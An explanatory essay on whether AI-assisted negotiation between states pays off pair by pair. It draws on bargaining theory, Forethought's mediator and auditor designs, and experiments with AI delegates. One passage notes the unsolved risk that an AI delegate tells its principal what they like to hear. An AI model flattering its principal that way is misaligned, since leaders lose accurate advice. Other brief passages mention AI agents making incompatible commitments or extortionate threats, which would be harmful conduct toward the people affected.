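# Does AI help in negotiation pay off one pair of states at a time?

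## What does it mean for AI's help in negotiation to pay off pair by pair?

States do much of their diplomacy through bilateral deals, which are agreements between two states on matters such as who may fish where, how to share a river or what duty to charge on steel. AI systems can now take over parts of this work. They can prepare a negotiator, bargain on a government's behalf or mediate between two governments. If that help leads to better deals, it matters who has to adopt it before anyone benefits. Two willing states might gain as soon as both use it, or the gain might appear only once every state has joined.

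The United Kingdom and Norway hold fisheries talks every year, an everyday example of bilateral dealing. *Fisheries*, a notice from the British environment ministry, Defra, says their agreement for 2026 covers access to waters, an exchange of fishing quotas and cooperation on enforcement. Under the official record, published by the Scottish Government as *United Kingdom and Norway*, Norway transfers 657 tonnes of its North Sea herring quota to the UK, and in return Norwegian boats may catch 6,078 tonnes of Norway's own quota in British waters. The UK also receives 850 tonnes of Arctic cod, while Norway receives 400 tonnes of Greenland halibut and 250 tonnes each of ling and tusk. Presumably each side gave up fish, or access, that it valued less than what it got back.

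The two governments need not be on good terms. In October 2026, Norway and Russia agreed on their Barents Sea catch quotas for 2027 amid continuing conflicts over access to fishing grounds and ports (Nilsen, 2026, *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas*). The Norwegian fisheries minister said the deal brought the first rise in the cod quota in six years (Bye, 2026, *Norway and Russia Have Reached a Fisheries Agreement for 2027*).

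### Joint gains, and where AI comes in

The joint gain from a deal is the total that both parties get beyond what they would have had without it. Researchers can't determine it from the text of a treaty, but they can measure it in the laboratory, where they know how much each side cares about each issue. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, staged a dispute between a buyer and a seller over a basketball jersey. Each side had 100 points to spread over the issues, walking away counted as zero, and the joint result was the buyer's points plus the seller's.

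A joint gain is possible when the two sides care about the issues to different degrees. In their numbers, the buyer put 57 points on getting a refund and 14 on keeping a bad review of the seller online. The average seller put about 39 points on refusing the refund and 30 on getting the review removed. If the seller pays and the buyer takes the review down, the total is 57 + 30 = 87 points. The opposite bargain, with no refund and the review left up, yields 14 + 39 = 53. But a larger total does not guarantee that both sides prefer that bargain. This seller gets 30 points from the first bargain and 39 from the second, and would want something extra, such as an apology, to agree to the first.

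In talks like these, AI negotiation support works for one party, as an adviser, a coach, or a delegate that makes and answers offers on the party's behalf. An AI mediator serves both parties and proposes terms without deciding for them. Hale and Gratch built their mediator on OpenAI's GPT-5 and told it to stay neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. It could see both sides' preferences and step in after any message.

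A mediator can also start work before the parties meet. The system in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) talks privately with each party to prepare them for a negotiation in which they look for trades across issues that suit both. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, describes a more ambitious design. Each side has a delegate that learns what that side wants. The delegates talk through a neutral mediator, which can receive private information from both without passing it on. The mediator searches for terms that both sides would think well of and sends them back through the delegates.

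### The claim and its rival

The pair-by-pair claim is that the total benefit of AI's help in negotiation is the sum of what each participating pair of states gains, whatever other states do. If Norway and the UK find a better quota swap with an AI mediator, they keep the improvement even if no other government uses the technology. The rival view is that the benefit appears only when every required party takes part. Neither view belongs to a school of thought. The pair-by-pair claim draws on research into bargaining, game theory and AI policy, and people who contributed one part of it have not necessarily endorsed the rest.

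A gain that only two states have to sign for may still depend on a wider agreement. The herring swap needs only two governments, Norway and the UK, but they agreed on it to support a three-party agreement on how to set the total allowable catch, from which each party takes its share. The access that Norway receives in the swap equals 1.85% of that total. The third party is the European Union, which fishes the same stock, and a cap that one of the three ignored would protect the fish much less.

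### The formula

The additive claim has an exact form, which the computer scientists Deng and Papadimitriou brought into game theory in 1994. Draw each player as a dot and connect the dots with lines, each carrying a number. In the account that *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality* (2014) gives of the model, the number is the value of cooperation between the two players, and a group is worth the sum of the numbers on the lines inside it. With notation close to that of *Learning Cooperative Games* (2015), this becomes:

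V(S) = Σ v(i, j), summed over all pairs i, j in which both states belong to S

Here, S is the set of states that take part, v(i, j) is the extra joint gain that states i and j get from AI's help when both take part, and V(S) is the total benefit. Both papers deal with abstract players, so treating those players as states needs its own evidence.

The pair-by-pair assumption is strong. Twenty states form 190 pairs, and under the formula the values of those pairs determine the value of all 1,048,576 groups the states could form. The assumption fails if a third state's arrival changes what the first two gain from each other, or if some benefit needs three states at once. In principle, one could test this by measuring what three states gain together and comparing it with the sum of their three pairs' gains. The formula also leaves out effects on states that did not join, which a deal between two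 others may help or harm.

If each pair among five states gains 1 from AI's help, the full benefit is 10, because five states form ten pairs. For comparison, suppose an all-or-nothing benefit is also worth 10, but only once all five states take part.

| States taking part | Benefit if additive over pairs | Added by the latest state | All-or-nothing benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
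| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

If AI's help adds one unit of benefit for each pair of participating states, k states gain k(k − 1)/2 units in total, so the benefit grows faster than the number of states. The second state to join adds 1 unit and the fifth adds 4. When three of five states have joined, they get only 30% of the possible benefit (3 of 10 units), though they are 60% of the states.

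The first row of the table matters in practice because a lone adopter of a shared tool gains nothing. One government cannot use a mediator by itself, for example. But a state can bring its own AI adviser to talks with a counterpart that has none, and it may well do better that way. Only experiments can settle whether the joint gain also grows or the better-equipped side just takes a larger share of the same total. The formula assigns zero to a pair in which only one state takes part.

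Real pairs of states differ greatly in how much they have to bargain over, so the number of adopters is a poor guide to the benefit. If one of the ten pairs among five states has a gain of 20 and the other nine have a gain of 1 each, the full benefit is 29. If only the two states in the high-gain pair adopt, they get 20 of the 29 units, or 69%. If one of those two stays out and the other four states adopt, those four get 6 units, or 21%.

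### When some states stay out

The gap between a benefit that adds up over pairs and an all-or-nothing benefit widens as the number of states grows. Suppose each of 20 states adopts AI help with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Both members of a given pair then adopt it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Because expected values add, the expected benefit is 64% of the total if the benefit is additive over pairs. This share is the same with five states or a hundred, and whether or not all pairs are worth the same amount. An all-or-nothing benefit requires all 20 states to adopt, which has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. With five states, the probability is about 33%.

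This calculation assumes that states decide independently, which is doubtful because governments watch one another. If all 20 states adopted together with probability 0.8, and otherwise none did, the expected share would be 80% for both kinds of benefit. If exactly four states always refused and the other 16 adopted, the all-or-nothing benefit would never appear, but the adopters would still form 120 of the 190 pairs, or 63%. That is the lowest expected share an additive benefit can have when all pairs count equally and 16 states adopt on average, however the states influence each other.

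### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists have studied the same contrast for public goods, which serve everyone, whoever contributes to them. An aggregation rule describes how individual contributions combine into the shared result, and Jack Hirshleifer compared three such rules in 1983. Under the sum rule, contributions add up, as donations to a common fund do. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the result, as with a city wall that keeps attackers out only as well as its lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine and one success serves everybody. Under a threshold rule, which was not among the three, the result appears once enough parties contribute.

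Real problems can fall between these cases. In a later correction to his paper, Hirshleifer ranked the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplied each by a weight and added the results. This gives the plain sum if every weight is 1, and the weakest link if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the others have 0. If the weights shrink gradually from the smallest contribution to the largest, a low contributor does more damage than under a plain sum but can't ruin the whole result.

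The pair-by-pair formula combines two of his rules. Within a pair, the state that does less decides the outcome, since one refusal prevents a deal. The gains from all the pairs are then added together. The weakest link still matters, but a refusal only does damage in the pairs that include the refusing state. That is why the 20-state example compares 0.8 to the power of 2, for a pair, with 0.8 to the power of 20, for all 20 states.

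Hirshleifer's work also supplies an objection to that example, which is that the rule affects how willing people are to contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this by having people contribute one after another. Theory predicted that free riding, or leaving the effort to others, would be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under best shot, and the experiments strongly confirmed it. Under a weakest-link rule, nobody can rely on the efforts of others, because a party that falls short lowers its own result too. A state that knows its refusal would sink the whole agreement may therefore be more likely to join than one that would miss only its own deals, so using 0.8 for both kinds of benefit favors the pair-by-pair side. The correction would have to be large, though, because all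 20 states would join with a probability of 64% only if each adopted with a probability of nearly 98%.

### Building a tool and using it

Best shot fairly describes how a negotiation tool gets built, since one good version can serve many users. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) names automated negotiation among the AI applications that could help "labs and nations" find alternatives to racing each other. It observes that one actor can often speed up a helpful application alone, for instance by collecting training data, writing a benchmark or improving the interface, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may need consensus. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explain that a breakthrough counts no matter who makes it, but if some developers hold back, others may fill the gap. The appendices also address the worry that any work on AI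 applications brings more dangerous systems closer. Negotiation tools seem peripheral to core AI progress, so speeding them up probably has very little effect on it.

This argument is about who can build a tool, not who can benefit from one. A company could release an excellent AI mediator without anyone's consent, and every government could then use it. But Norway wouldn't get a better herring deal with the UK until the UK accepted the same mediator. Building the tool takes one willing actor and a bilateral gain takes two willing states, while a worldwide limit on the computing power used for AI might take almost every state that has the chips.

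Forethought's *Sketches* predict that diplomacy will probably adopt AI negotiation tools more slowly than business, where companies have a commercial reason to want cheaper and faster ways to negotiate. They also concede that the security high-stakes negotiations would require is not yet possible, and that a party will sometimes do best by misleading the mediator about what it wants. A related tool in the same collection, which would match people who could usefully trade or work together, is worth little while few people use it, so Forethought suggests starting in small niches. For a mediator between states, the smallest niche that works is a single pair.

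## How can AI help two states reach a deal they would otherwise miss?

Two states can miss a deal that both would have preferred to what happened instead. War is the most destructive example. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) pointed out that both sides always lose something by fighting, so both would gain by agreeing on the war's result beforehand and not fighting. He gave two main reasons why rational leaders fail to do this. States hold private information that they have reasons to misrepresent, and they can't always trust each other to keep a promise. He set aside mistakes caused by the complexity of the world, because he wanted to know how even rational leaders could end up fighting. But real negotiators do run out of time to work through that complexity, and AI can probably help most with this. It can do less about secrets and bluffing, and least about states' inability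 to trust each other's promises.

### Searching for a package

As in the jersey dispute, two states can raise their joint gain by trading concessions on issues they value differently. They can easily do this by hand with two issues. But ten issues with five possible settlements each make about 9.8 million packages, and a delegation can discuss perhaps a few dozen. Software could score every package if it knew what both sides want. Forethought expects AI to relieve this shortage of time and attention by exploring a large range of possible agreements.

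Packages also help when an issue seems impossible to divide. Fearon notes that states can pay each other or bring in other issues, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. They could also take turns. The immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War was which prince would take the Spanish throne, and in principle the two candidates could have alternated. A program would have quickly generated that option, but alternating kings would have broken so many conventions that no government could have won support for it at home.

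Better search may also have a drawback. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* quotes an argument by the political scientist Oran Young that negotiators who know exactly which deals are possible will each push for the one that suits them best. Negotiators who don't know have a reason to explore together, which makes deadlock less likely, though they may miss some joint gains. If Young is right, an AI mediator should perhaps propose a few good packages without revealing every possible deal.

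### When both sides expect to win

Fearon illustrates his model with two players who must divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

Let the prize be worth 1, p be A's chance of winning a war, and c be each side's cost of war. A will accept any share above p − c, and B will let A have any share below p + c. The bargaining range between these limits is 2c wide, so it exists because war is costly.

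The range can vanish if the two sides disagree about p. Suppose each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A puts its chance of winning at 0.85, so it wants at least 0.75. B puts A's chance at 0.60, so it will concede at most 0.70.

| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | A needs at least | B concedes at most | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | None |
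| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A shared estimate of 0.70 restores the full range of possible deals. But some deal becomes possible as soon as the two sides' estimates differ by less than the combined cost of war, which is 0.2 here. An adviser that moved each side's estimate 0.05 toward the other's would be enough.

Forethought suggests that AI forecasters with strong track records could bring two governments' expectations closer together. This should work best when both governments have the same facts but interpret them differently. It is harder when one knows something the other doesn't.

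Japan and Russia missed such a deal in 1904. According to Fearon, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it announced this, and explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan less likely to win. A trusted AI inspector might have confirmed Japan's strength without revealing the plan. But even a report that said only that Japan had an even chance could have led Russia to reinforce, and Japan's estimate depended on attacking immediately.

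Talk alone does little to help two states reach a deal, because a state that would not fight has good reason to claim that it would. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador over Serbia on 21 July 1914, but three days earlier the German state secretary, Jagow, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." A government can make a threat believable by doing something a bluffer wouldn't, such as mobilizing troops, but this can itself cause the war. AI delegates could exchange thousands of messages an hour and still not make threats more believable, unless someone can check what they say.

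### What bluffing costs

In a simple case, economists have calculated how much bargainers must lose because of private information. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) considers a seller with one object and a potential buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can ensure a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, if neither side may expect to lose by taking part and nobody else puts in money. The proof assumes that the two values are independent, that each can fall anywhere in its range, and that the ranges overlap.

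Suppose both figures are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile sale went through, the average gain would be 1/6, counting a failure to trade as zero. The best possible procedure produces a sale only when value exceeds cost by at least 1/4. Writing d for value minus cost, which has a density of 1 − d when it is positive, the average gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which equals 9/64

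This is 27/32 of the full gain, or about 84%.

A simple game achieves this maximum. Both parties name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. The seller does best by asking for two-thirds of her cost plus 1/4, and the buyer by offering two-thirds of his value plus 1/12. If her cost is 0.4 and his value is 0.6, she asks for about 0.52 and he offers about 0.48. They lose a sale worth 0.2 because each tried to get a better price, she by asking for more than her cost and he by offering less than his value.

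A more skilled mediator can't overcome this limit, because the proof covers mediators too. For any bargaining game, one can build a coordinator that asks both parties for their true figures in confidence and then makes the moves they would have made themselves. This leads to the same outcome as the original game, so the same limit applies.

The table compares this best procedure with three others. The total in the last row includes what the broker keeps.

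| Procedure | Worthwhile sales that happen | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|
| A sale whenever value exceeds cost (impossible without outside money) | 100% | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| Best procedure without outside money | 56% | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 |
| Fixed price of 1/2, take it or leave it | 50% | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| Broker that maximizes its own profit | 25% | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 |

The best procedure misses 44% of the worthwhile sales but only 16% of the possible gain, because the sales it misses are those with the least to gain. A mediator that knew nothing and always posted a price of 1/2 would achieve 89% of the best procedure's gain. So with a single issue, a sophisticated mediator adds little.

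Who runs the mediator matters more. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker who controls the only channel for trade and wants to profit from it will allow a sale only when the buyer values the good at least 1/2 more than the seller does. The broker keeps half of the total gain, leaving buyer and seller with 1/24 between them, less than a third of what they could have had. A sponsor could make every worthwhile sale possible, but the subsidy would have to be at least 1/6, which is as much as all the sales are worth.

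### Which assumptions AI could change

The theorem assumes that nobody can check the two figures. AI might make it possible to check facts that leave records, such as production costs, stockpiles or budgets. In the example, verifying one side's figure would be enough. If an auditor could establish the seller's cost, they could set the price at that cost, and the buyer would accept whenever a sale was worthwhile. But the buyer would then get the whole gain, so the seller has little reason to agree to the audit.

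An auditor can't look up how badly a government wants an island, or how many casualties it would accept to keep it. AI also can't remove a sovereign state's right to walk away, which is another of the theorem's assumptions.

Adding issues to a negotiation can help or hurt. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) analyzes trade between two parties with two assets. If the assets are worth more together than apart and each party owns one, full efficiency is possible. For example, if two states each own half of a railway, either may value completing the line more than the other values keeping its half. If one party owns both assets, however, efficiency is possible only when the assets are substitutes, worth less together than the sum of their separate values. An AI mediator that adds issues therefore needs to choose them with care.

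Figueroa and Skreta also point to earlier work on linking a large number of independent decisions. The idea is roughly that in a negotiation over fifty issues, a state can claim that any one of them is vital but can't plausibly claim that all of them are. If a mediator gives each side a limited number of such claims, a state that exaggerates on one issue has fewer claims left for the others, and the losses from private information shrink as the number of issues grows. AI could make it practical to negotiate over that many issues.

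### Does the theorem matter in practice?

Because of results like this one, Forethought's design for automated negotiation is meant only to ensure that lying to the mediator rarely helps, helps only a little, or helps in circumstances that are hard to recognize.

Readers of the design disagreed about whether this aim makes sense. One commenter asked why anyone should try to improve on the theorem. If some loss is unavoidable, the commenter argued, a designer might as well reward complete honesty and accept the loss, or else break the theorem's assumptions, perhaps by making each negotiation part of a longer game in which information revealed today affects later talks, much as a credit score affects later loans. One reply was that the assumptions are easy to break because the theorem assumes perfectly rational players, and people may not bother to lie if the best lie is too hard to calculate.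 Another reply mentioned claims that the losses are small in practice. The first commenter objected that a paper offered in support allowed each side only a few possible valuations, whereas real parties can have many.

Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example that supports the objection. If the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. But if there is even a small chance of any value in between, full efficiency becomes impossible again. The appeal to human limitations has a different weakness. It relies on people being unable to calculate their best lie, and an AI delegate might well calculate it for them.

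McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that the loss is at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that fully efficient trade is possible if the parties dislike risk enough, or if their wealth affects their choices enough, and that realistic figures can meet this condition. Their result may not carry over to governments, whose attitude to risk is hard to measure. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, found that in a setting similar to the uniform example, even the most efficient procedure favors leaving things as they are. For diplomacy, this bias may matter as much as the size of the loss.

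Given the theorem, it seems right to expect less from a perfect mediator but still to use one. At least in the uniform example, 84% of the gain remains available. The theorem also doesn't limit what two states can gain by finding a trade neither had thought of.

### A negotiator, an auditor and an arbitrator

Forethought has sketched tools for several of these obstacles. In its design for automated negotiation, each side's AI delegate reads the background documents, asks its principal about anything unclear, models how the talks are likely to go, and picks a strategy. If something important comes up and the delegate can't confidently predict what its principal would want, it asks. Finally, it returns with a proposal and an explanation of how hard it would be to get more. One unsolved problem is that a delegate may tell its principal what the principal likes to hear, which would be a serious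 fault in an adviser to a head of government.

The design for confidential monitoring lets one organization learn private facts about another without seeing its files. Two organizations, A and B, jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer about A. The auditor goes through A's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then reports its conclusions to both sides, along with how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Finally, the operator deletes A's data from the auditor's servers.

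Forethought considers this technically difficult, because the most useful versions would need to be very reliable. A state with something to hide could show the auditor fake records, so one of the suggested first projects is a system that tries to detect whether its surroundings are fake. The early uses Forethought has in mind are legal audits, financial audits and supply-chain checks, which are very different from counting another country's missiles.

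Cheap arbitration is meant for deals that parties avoid because a later dispute would cost too much. An AI arbitrator first reads the contract, and both sides confirm its interpretation before they sign. If a dispute arises, it collects documents and interviews each side. It then considers the case from several viewpoints, including each party's and that of legal precedent, and gives a reasoned judgment. If it finds evidence that is very likely fraudulent, it adds a small penalty. A losing party can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, or a larger one for human auditors, and can ultimately go to court.

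Two companies could use much of this design in a digital marketplace, where the evidence is already online. States would find it harder, because they tend to argue about what happened in the physical world, and Forethought says current systems can't handle conflicting digital evidence about that. The design also relies on courts that recognize the judgment or on money held in escrow, and two states couldn't put a border in escrow as they could a deposit.

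### Mediators inside secure hardware

A government that tells an AI mediator its true limits has to worry about who else can read them. One proposed solution is to run the mediator in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. The hardware can also give each side cryptographic proof of which program is running.

To start a negotiation, both states would inspect and approve the code, including the instructions to the AI model. Each state then encrypts its real position so that only the sealed environment can read it. The model looks for terms that both could accept and reports any it finds. If it finds none, it reports only that no deal is possible, and the system erases everything.

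Cryptography already lets several parties compute a result from secret inputs without revealing them, but it needs an exact formula in advance. A language model can work with a position such as "we would accept this limit if safety research is exempt" and suggest a definition of safety research that suits both sides.

The hardware protects secrets from the machine's operator, but it does not stop a state from lying to the mediator, and even a bare "no deal" reveals something about the other side's limit. If the talks concern a single number and a state can run the system repeatedly with different made-up limits, ten answers would narrow the other side's true limit to about a thousandth of the original range. The states would therefore have to restrict the number of attempts. They would also have to trust the maker of the chip, and verifying that the approved model is running would not show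 that the model is fair.

### Promises

Better information doesn't always bring a deal closer. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that most models of war based on private information imply that states would not fight if both sides knew everything. He finds that this fits the 1930s badly. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for years and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. By the end of August 1939, it was increasingly confident that it could not accept what he wanted, and it went to war as its uncertainty was falling. An excellent intelligence tool might have led Britain to decide on war sooner.

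Powell puts more weight on commitment problems, in which both sides prefer some deal to war but at least one would later have a reason to break it. He traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. In Fearon's model, such a shift can lead to war even when neither side has any secrets.

Suppose two states divide an income of 1 a year, and each values next year's income at 90% of this year's, so the income from now on is worth 10 in total. A war costs each side 1, and the winner takes all the income from then on. State A would win with a probability of 0.3 today but 0.7 from next year. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If B waits, A can demand 80% of the income every year from next year, leaving B with a share worth 2, which is all B could then expect from fighting. Even if A gave up all of this year's income, waiting would be worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to B,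 so B attacks now.

Both would prefer a permanent deal in which A takes 35%. B would get 6.5 instead of 6, and A would get 3.5 instead of the 2 it can expect from war now. But B knows that next year A could demand 80% and get 8.

Having an AI mediator find the 35% deal instantly wouldn't help. Monitoring could help if A agreed to limit the growth of its power, since B would see early on whether A was keeping its word. Fearon notes that a rising state can have a reason to give away or limit its new strength to avoid an attack. Forethought proposes AI arms inspectors for agreements that fail only because neither side trusts the other to comply, though someone would still have to respond to any cheating the inspectors reported. AI may also add to the problem, because an AI breakthrough could cause a large and rapid shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment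 problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

AI systems might eventually make promises that humans can't. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni imagines AI agents that can prove to each other what they will do, including conditional promises such as "I will do this if your program does that." This could remove the commitment problem, but the agents might still make incompatible commitments. One might commit to accepting no less than 50% of a resource while the other commits to demanding 70%. The agents can therefore end up in conflict even though the model has neither of Fearon's main causes, since it contains no private information and every commitment is credible. Forethought has a related worry that commitment tools could start a race to extort others with credible threats.

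The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that greater intelligence does not guarantee a deal. Two capable agents can hold different but reasonable views of what is fair, or start from different assumptions about whether a threat is a bluff. Such mismatches are more likely when developers build their systems separately. The Center argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev might not have avoided the Cuban Missile Crisis.

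### Many mediators, one model

Having everyone use the same model could reduce clashes between separately built systems, but it would also spread that model's faults across negotiations. Two delegates built on the same model would probably share many assumptions about fairness, and a single trusted mediator could serve many pairs of states. But if the model handles a certain kind of dispute badly, every mediator built on it is likely to do so, and if it is slightly biased toward one sort of argument, the same governments could lose a little in every negotiation.

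This matters for a benefit that adds up over pairs. Suppose that each of the 190 pairs among 20 states uses a mediator with a 5% chance of a serious failure. The expected number of failures is 9.5 whether or not they are independent. If they are independent, the actual number will usually be between 4 and 15. If they all come from one fault in one model, there is a 95% chance that no negotiation fails and a 5% chance that all 190 do. States could run several unrelated models and accept only terms that every model recommends, though they would then lose some good deals that only some of the models recommend.

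## What happens in experiments when one side, both sides or a mediator uses AI?

Negotiation researchers distinguish creating value, which raises the joint gain, from claiming value, which gets one side a larger share of it. AI that only helped its users claim value would move gains from one state to another without raising the total across all pairs. An experiment can separate the two effects if it varies who has the AI and measures what both sides get.

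### One adopter or two

Yadvinder Singh Rana, a professor of cross-cultural negotiation, had 120 experienced negotiators simulate complex business deals with or without ChatGPT. He gives the results in *The Future of Negotiation*, an episode of his podcast AI meets Negotiation Expertise. When only the buyers had AI, they gained 48.2% more than the sellers they faced. When only the sellers had it, they gained 40.6% more than their buyers. When both had it, the joint gain was 84.4% higher than in negotiations without AI, and the two sides' gains differed by 2.2%.

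The AI mainly helped people prepare. Rana first trained them for two and a half hours in using it for negotiation. They then had an hour with it to work out the other side's likely interests, rehearse the talks and collect possible solutions. During the 35-minute negotiation, they could consult it only in one three-minute break. The training may itself have made them better negotiators, so the gains may not all come from the model. An AI delegate might have quite different effects. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared advisers, coaches and delegates, but in three-player games.

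Rana's figures for one-sided and two-sided use have different baselines. The 48.2% compares a buyer with the seller in the same negotiation, so it measures how they split the joint gain, not whether that gain grew. If both sides' gains are on the same scale, the buyer got about 60% of the total. The table shows two possibilities for one-sided use, with the joint gain without AI set at 100 and assumed to be split evenly.

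| Who has AI | Joint gain | Buyer gets | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Buyer only, if the joint gain stays the same | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Buyer only, if the joint gain rises by 24% | 124 | 74 | 50 |
| Both | 184 | about 92 | about 92 |

If only the buyer has AI and the joint gain stays at 100, the buyer's AI leaves the seller 10 points worse off. The seller avoids a loss only if the buyer's AI raises the joint gain by at least 24%. The buyer gets 60 points if the joint gain stays at 100 and 74 if it rises by 24%, but about 92 when both sides have AI. If these figures carried over to negotiations between states, a state with a good AI adviser should want its counterpart to have one too, unless its own adviser alone raised the joint gain by more than half.

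One reason to doubt the figures is the small sample. The 120 people made only 60 pairs, so each of the four arrangements would have had 15 negotiations if Rana divided them evenly, and a few failed talks could shift an average by a lot. Another is that his account of how the gains arose is inconsistent. He says in the episode that both sides did better even though they shared less information, but according to a summary of his paper in the same episode, written by Claude, information sharing rose by 28.7%.

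In another episode, *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, Rana suggests that negotiators who prepare with AI have less need to build trust and reveal their interests first, because each side explores many scenarios with the model beforehand and arrives with options that might suit the other. He says this theory needs much more study and that the research is still going on. He also has a commercial interest in the result, since he advises sales and procurement teams on preparing with AI.

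### When one side has the better agent

Once AI is common, the usual inequality may be that one side has a better model than the other. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI delegates negotiate the prices of real electronics, vehicles and homes. Both delegates knew the retail price. The buyer's also knew its own budget, and the seller's had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. Their baseline was a negotiation between two copies of DeepSeek-R1.

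Buyers with a weak delegate paid 1% to 2% more than the baseline when the seller had the strong one. Sellers with a weak delegate received 9.5% less on average, and 14% less with GPT-3.5. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes the 14% as lost profit, but the calculation uses the sale price, so the percentage loss of profit would have been larger. If a merchant buys an item for $800 and sells it for $1,000, a 2% change in price is $20, or 10% of the profit.

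This design can show only how AI affects claiming, because every extra dollar the buyer pays goes to the seller and the comparison covers only the 39 cases in which all the model pairings agreed on a sale. It suggests that the value of a good delegate depends on the role. The choice of the seller's model changed the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points against a GPT-3.5 buyer, while the choice of the buyer's model changed it by at most 2.6 points against a GPT-3.5 seller. One reason may be that the seller's delegate had the wholesale cost to use in bargaining.

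Weak delegates also hurt their own side by making mistakes that even an unskilled opponent could exploit. Many told the seller their budget although their instructions discouraged it. The seller then asked for that amount, even if it was above the retail price, and some buyers accepted. Stanford's summary describes an agent that had $500 to spend on an iPhone and agreed to pay $900. The DeepSeek models and the newest GPT models in the experiment did not pay more than the retail price.

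In *Project Deal* (2026), a test by the AI company Anthropic, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI delegates then traded real goods for them without further human input. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and carried out the trades from only one. In two versions, each person had an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20.

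People with the weaker delegate, Haiku, did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average fairness rating was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Some of those deals may have created value that Haiku would have missed, but when delegates compete for the same goods, an extra purchase by one person can prevent a purchase by someone else.

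### AI against people, and AI on both sides

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), MBA students negotiated with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. GPT-5 had a clear advantage when only the price of a property was at stake, taking 60.3% of a fixed joint gain in 68 negotiations with the students as sellers. The students also negotiated a job offer with seven issues, just after the researchers had coached them on how to trade across those issues. In these 40 negotiations, the students got 53.8% of the joint gain, which was not significantly different from GPT-5's share.

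Zhu, Cui and colleagues measured value creation in another job-offer negotiation, comparing pairs of students with pairs of identical AI delegates. The 23 student pairs reached an average joint gain of 0.874, on a scale that apparently ends at 1. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.960, about 10% more, but two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.800, significantly less than the students. The researchers then added software that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round. With this software, none of the models did significantly worse than the students, and weaker models improved most. AI on both sides can therefore create value, though a poor setup can lose some.

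If 1 is the maximum, the student pairs could have raised their joint gain by at most 14%. Rana's 84.4% rise is possible only if negotiators without AI get no more than 54% of what is available. Rana's case may have been harder, or many of his unaided pairs may have failed to agree. Either way, the figure is a poor guide to what AI would add for negotiators who already do well.

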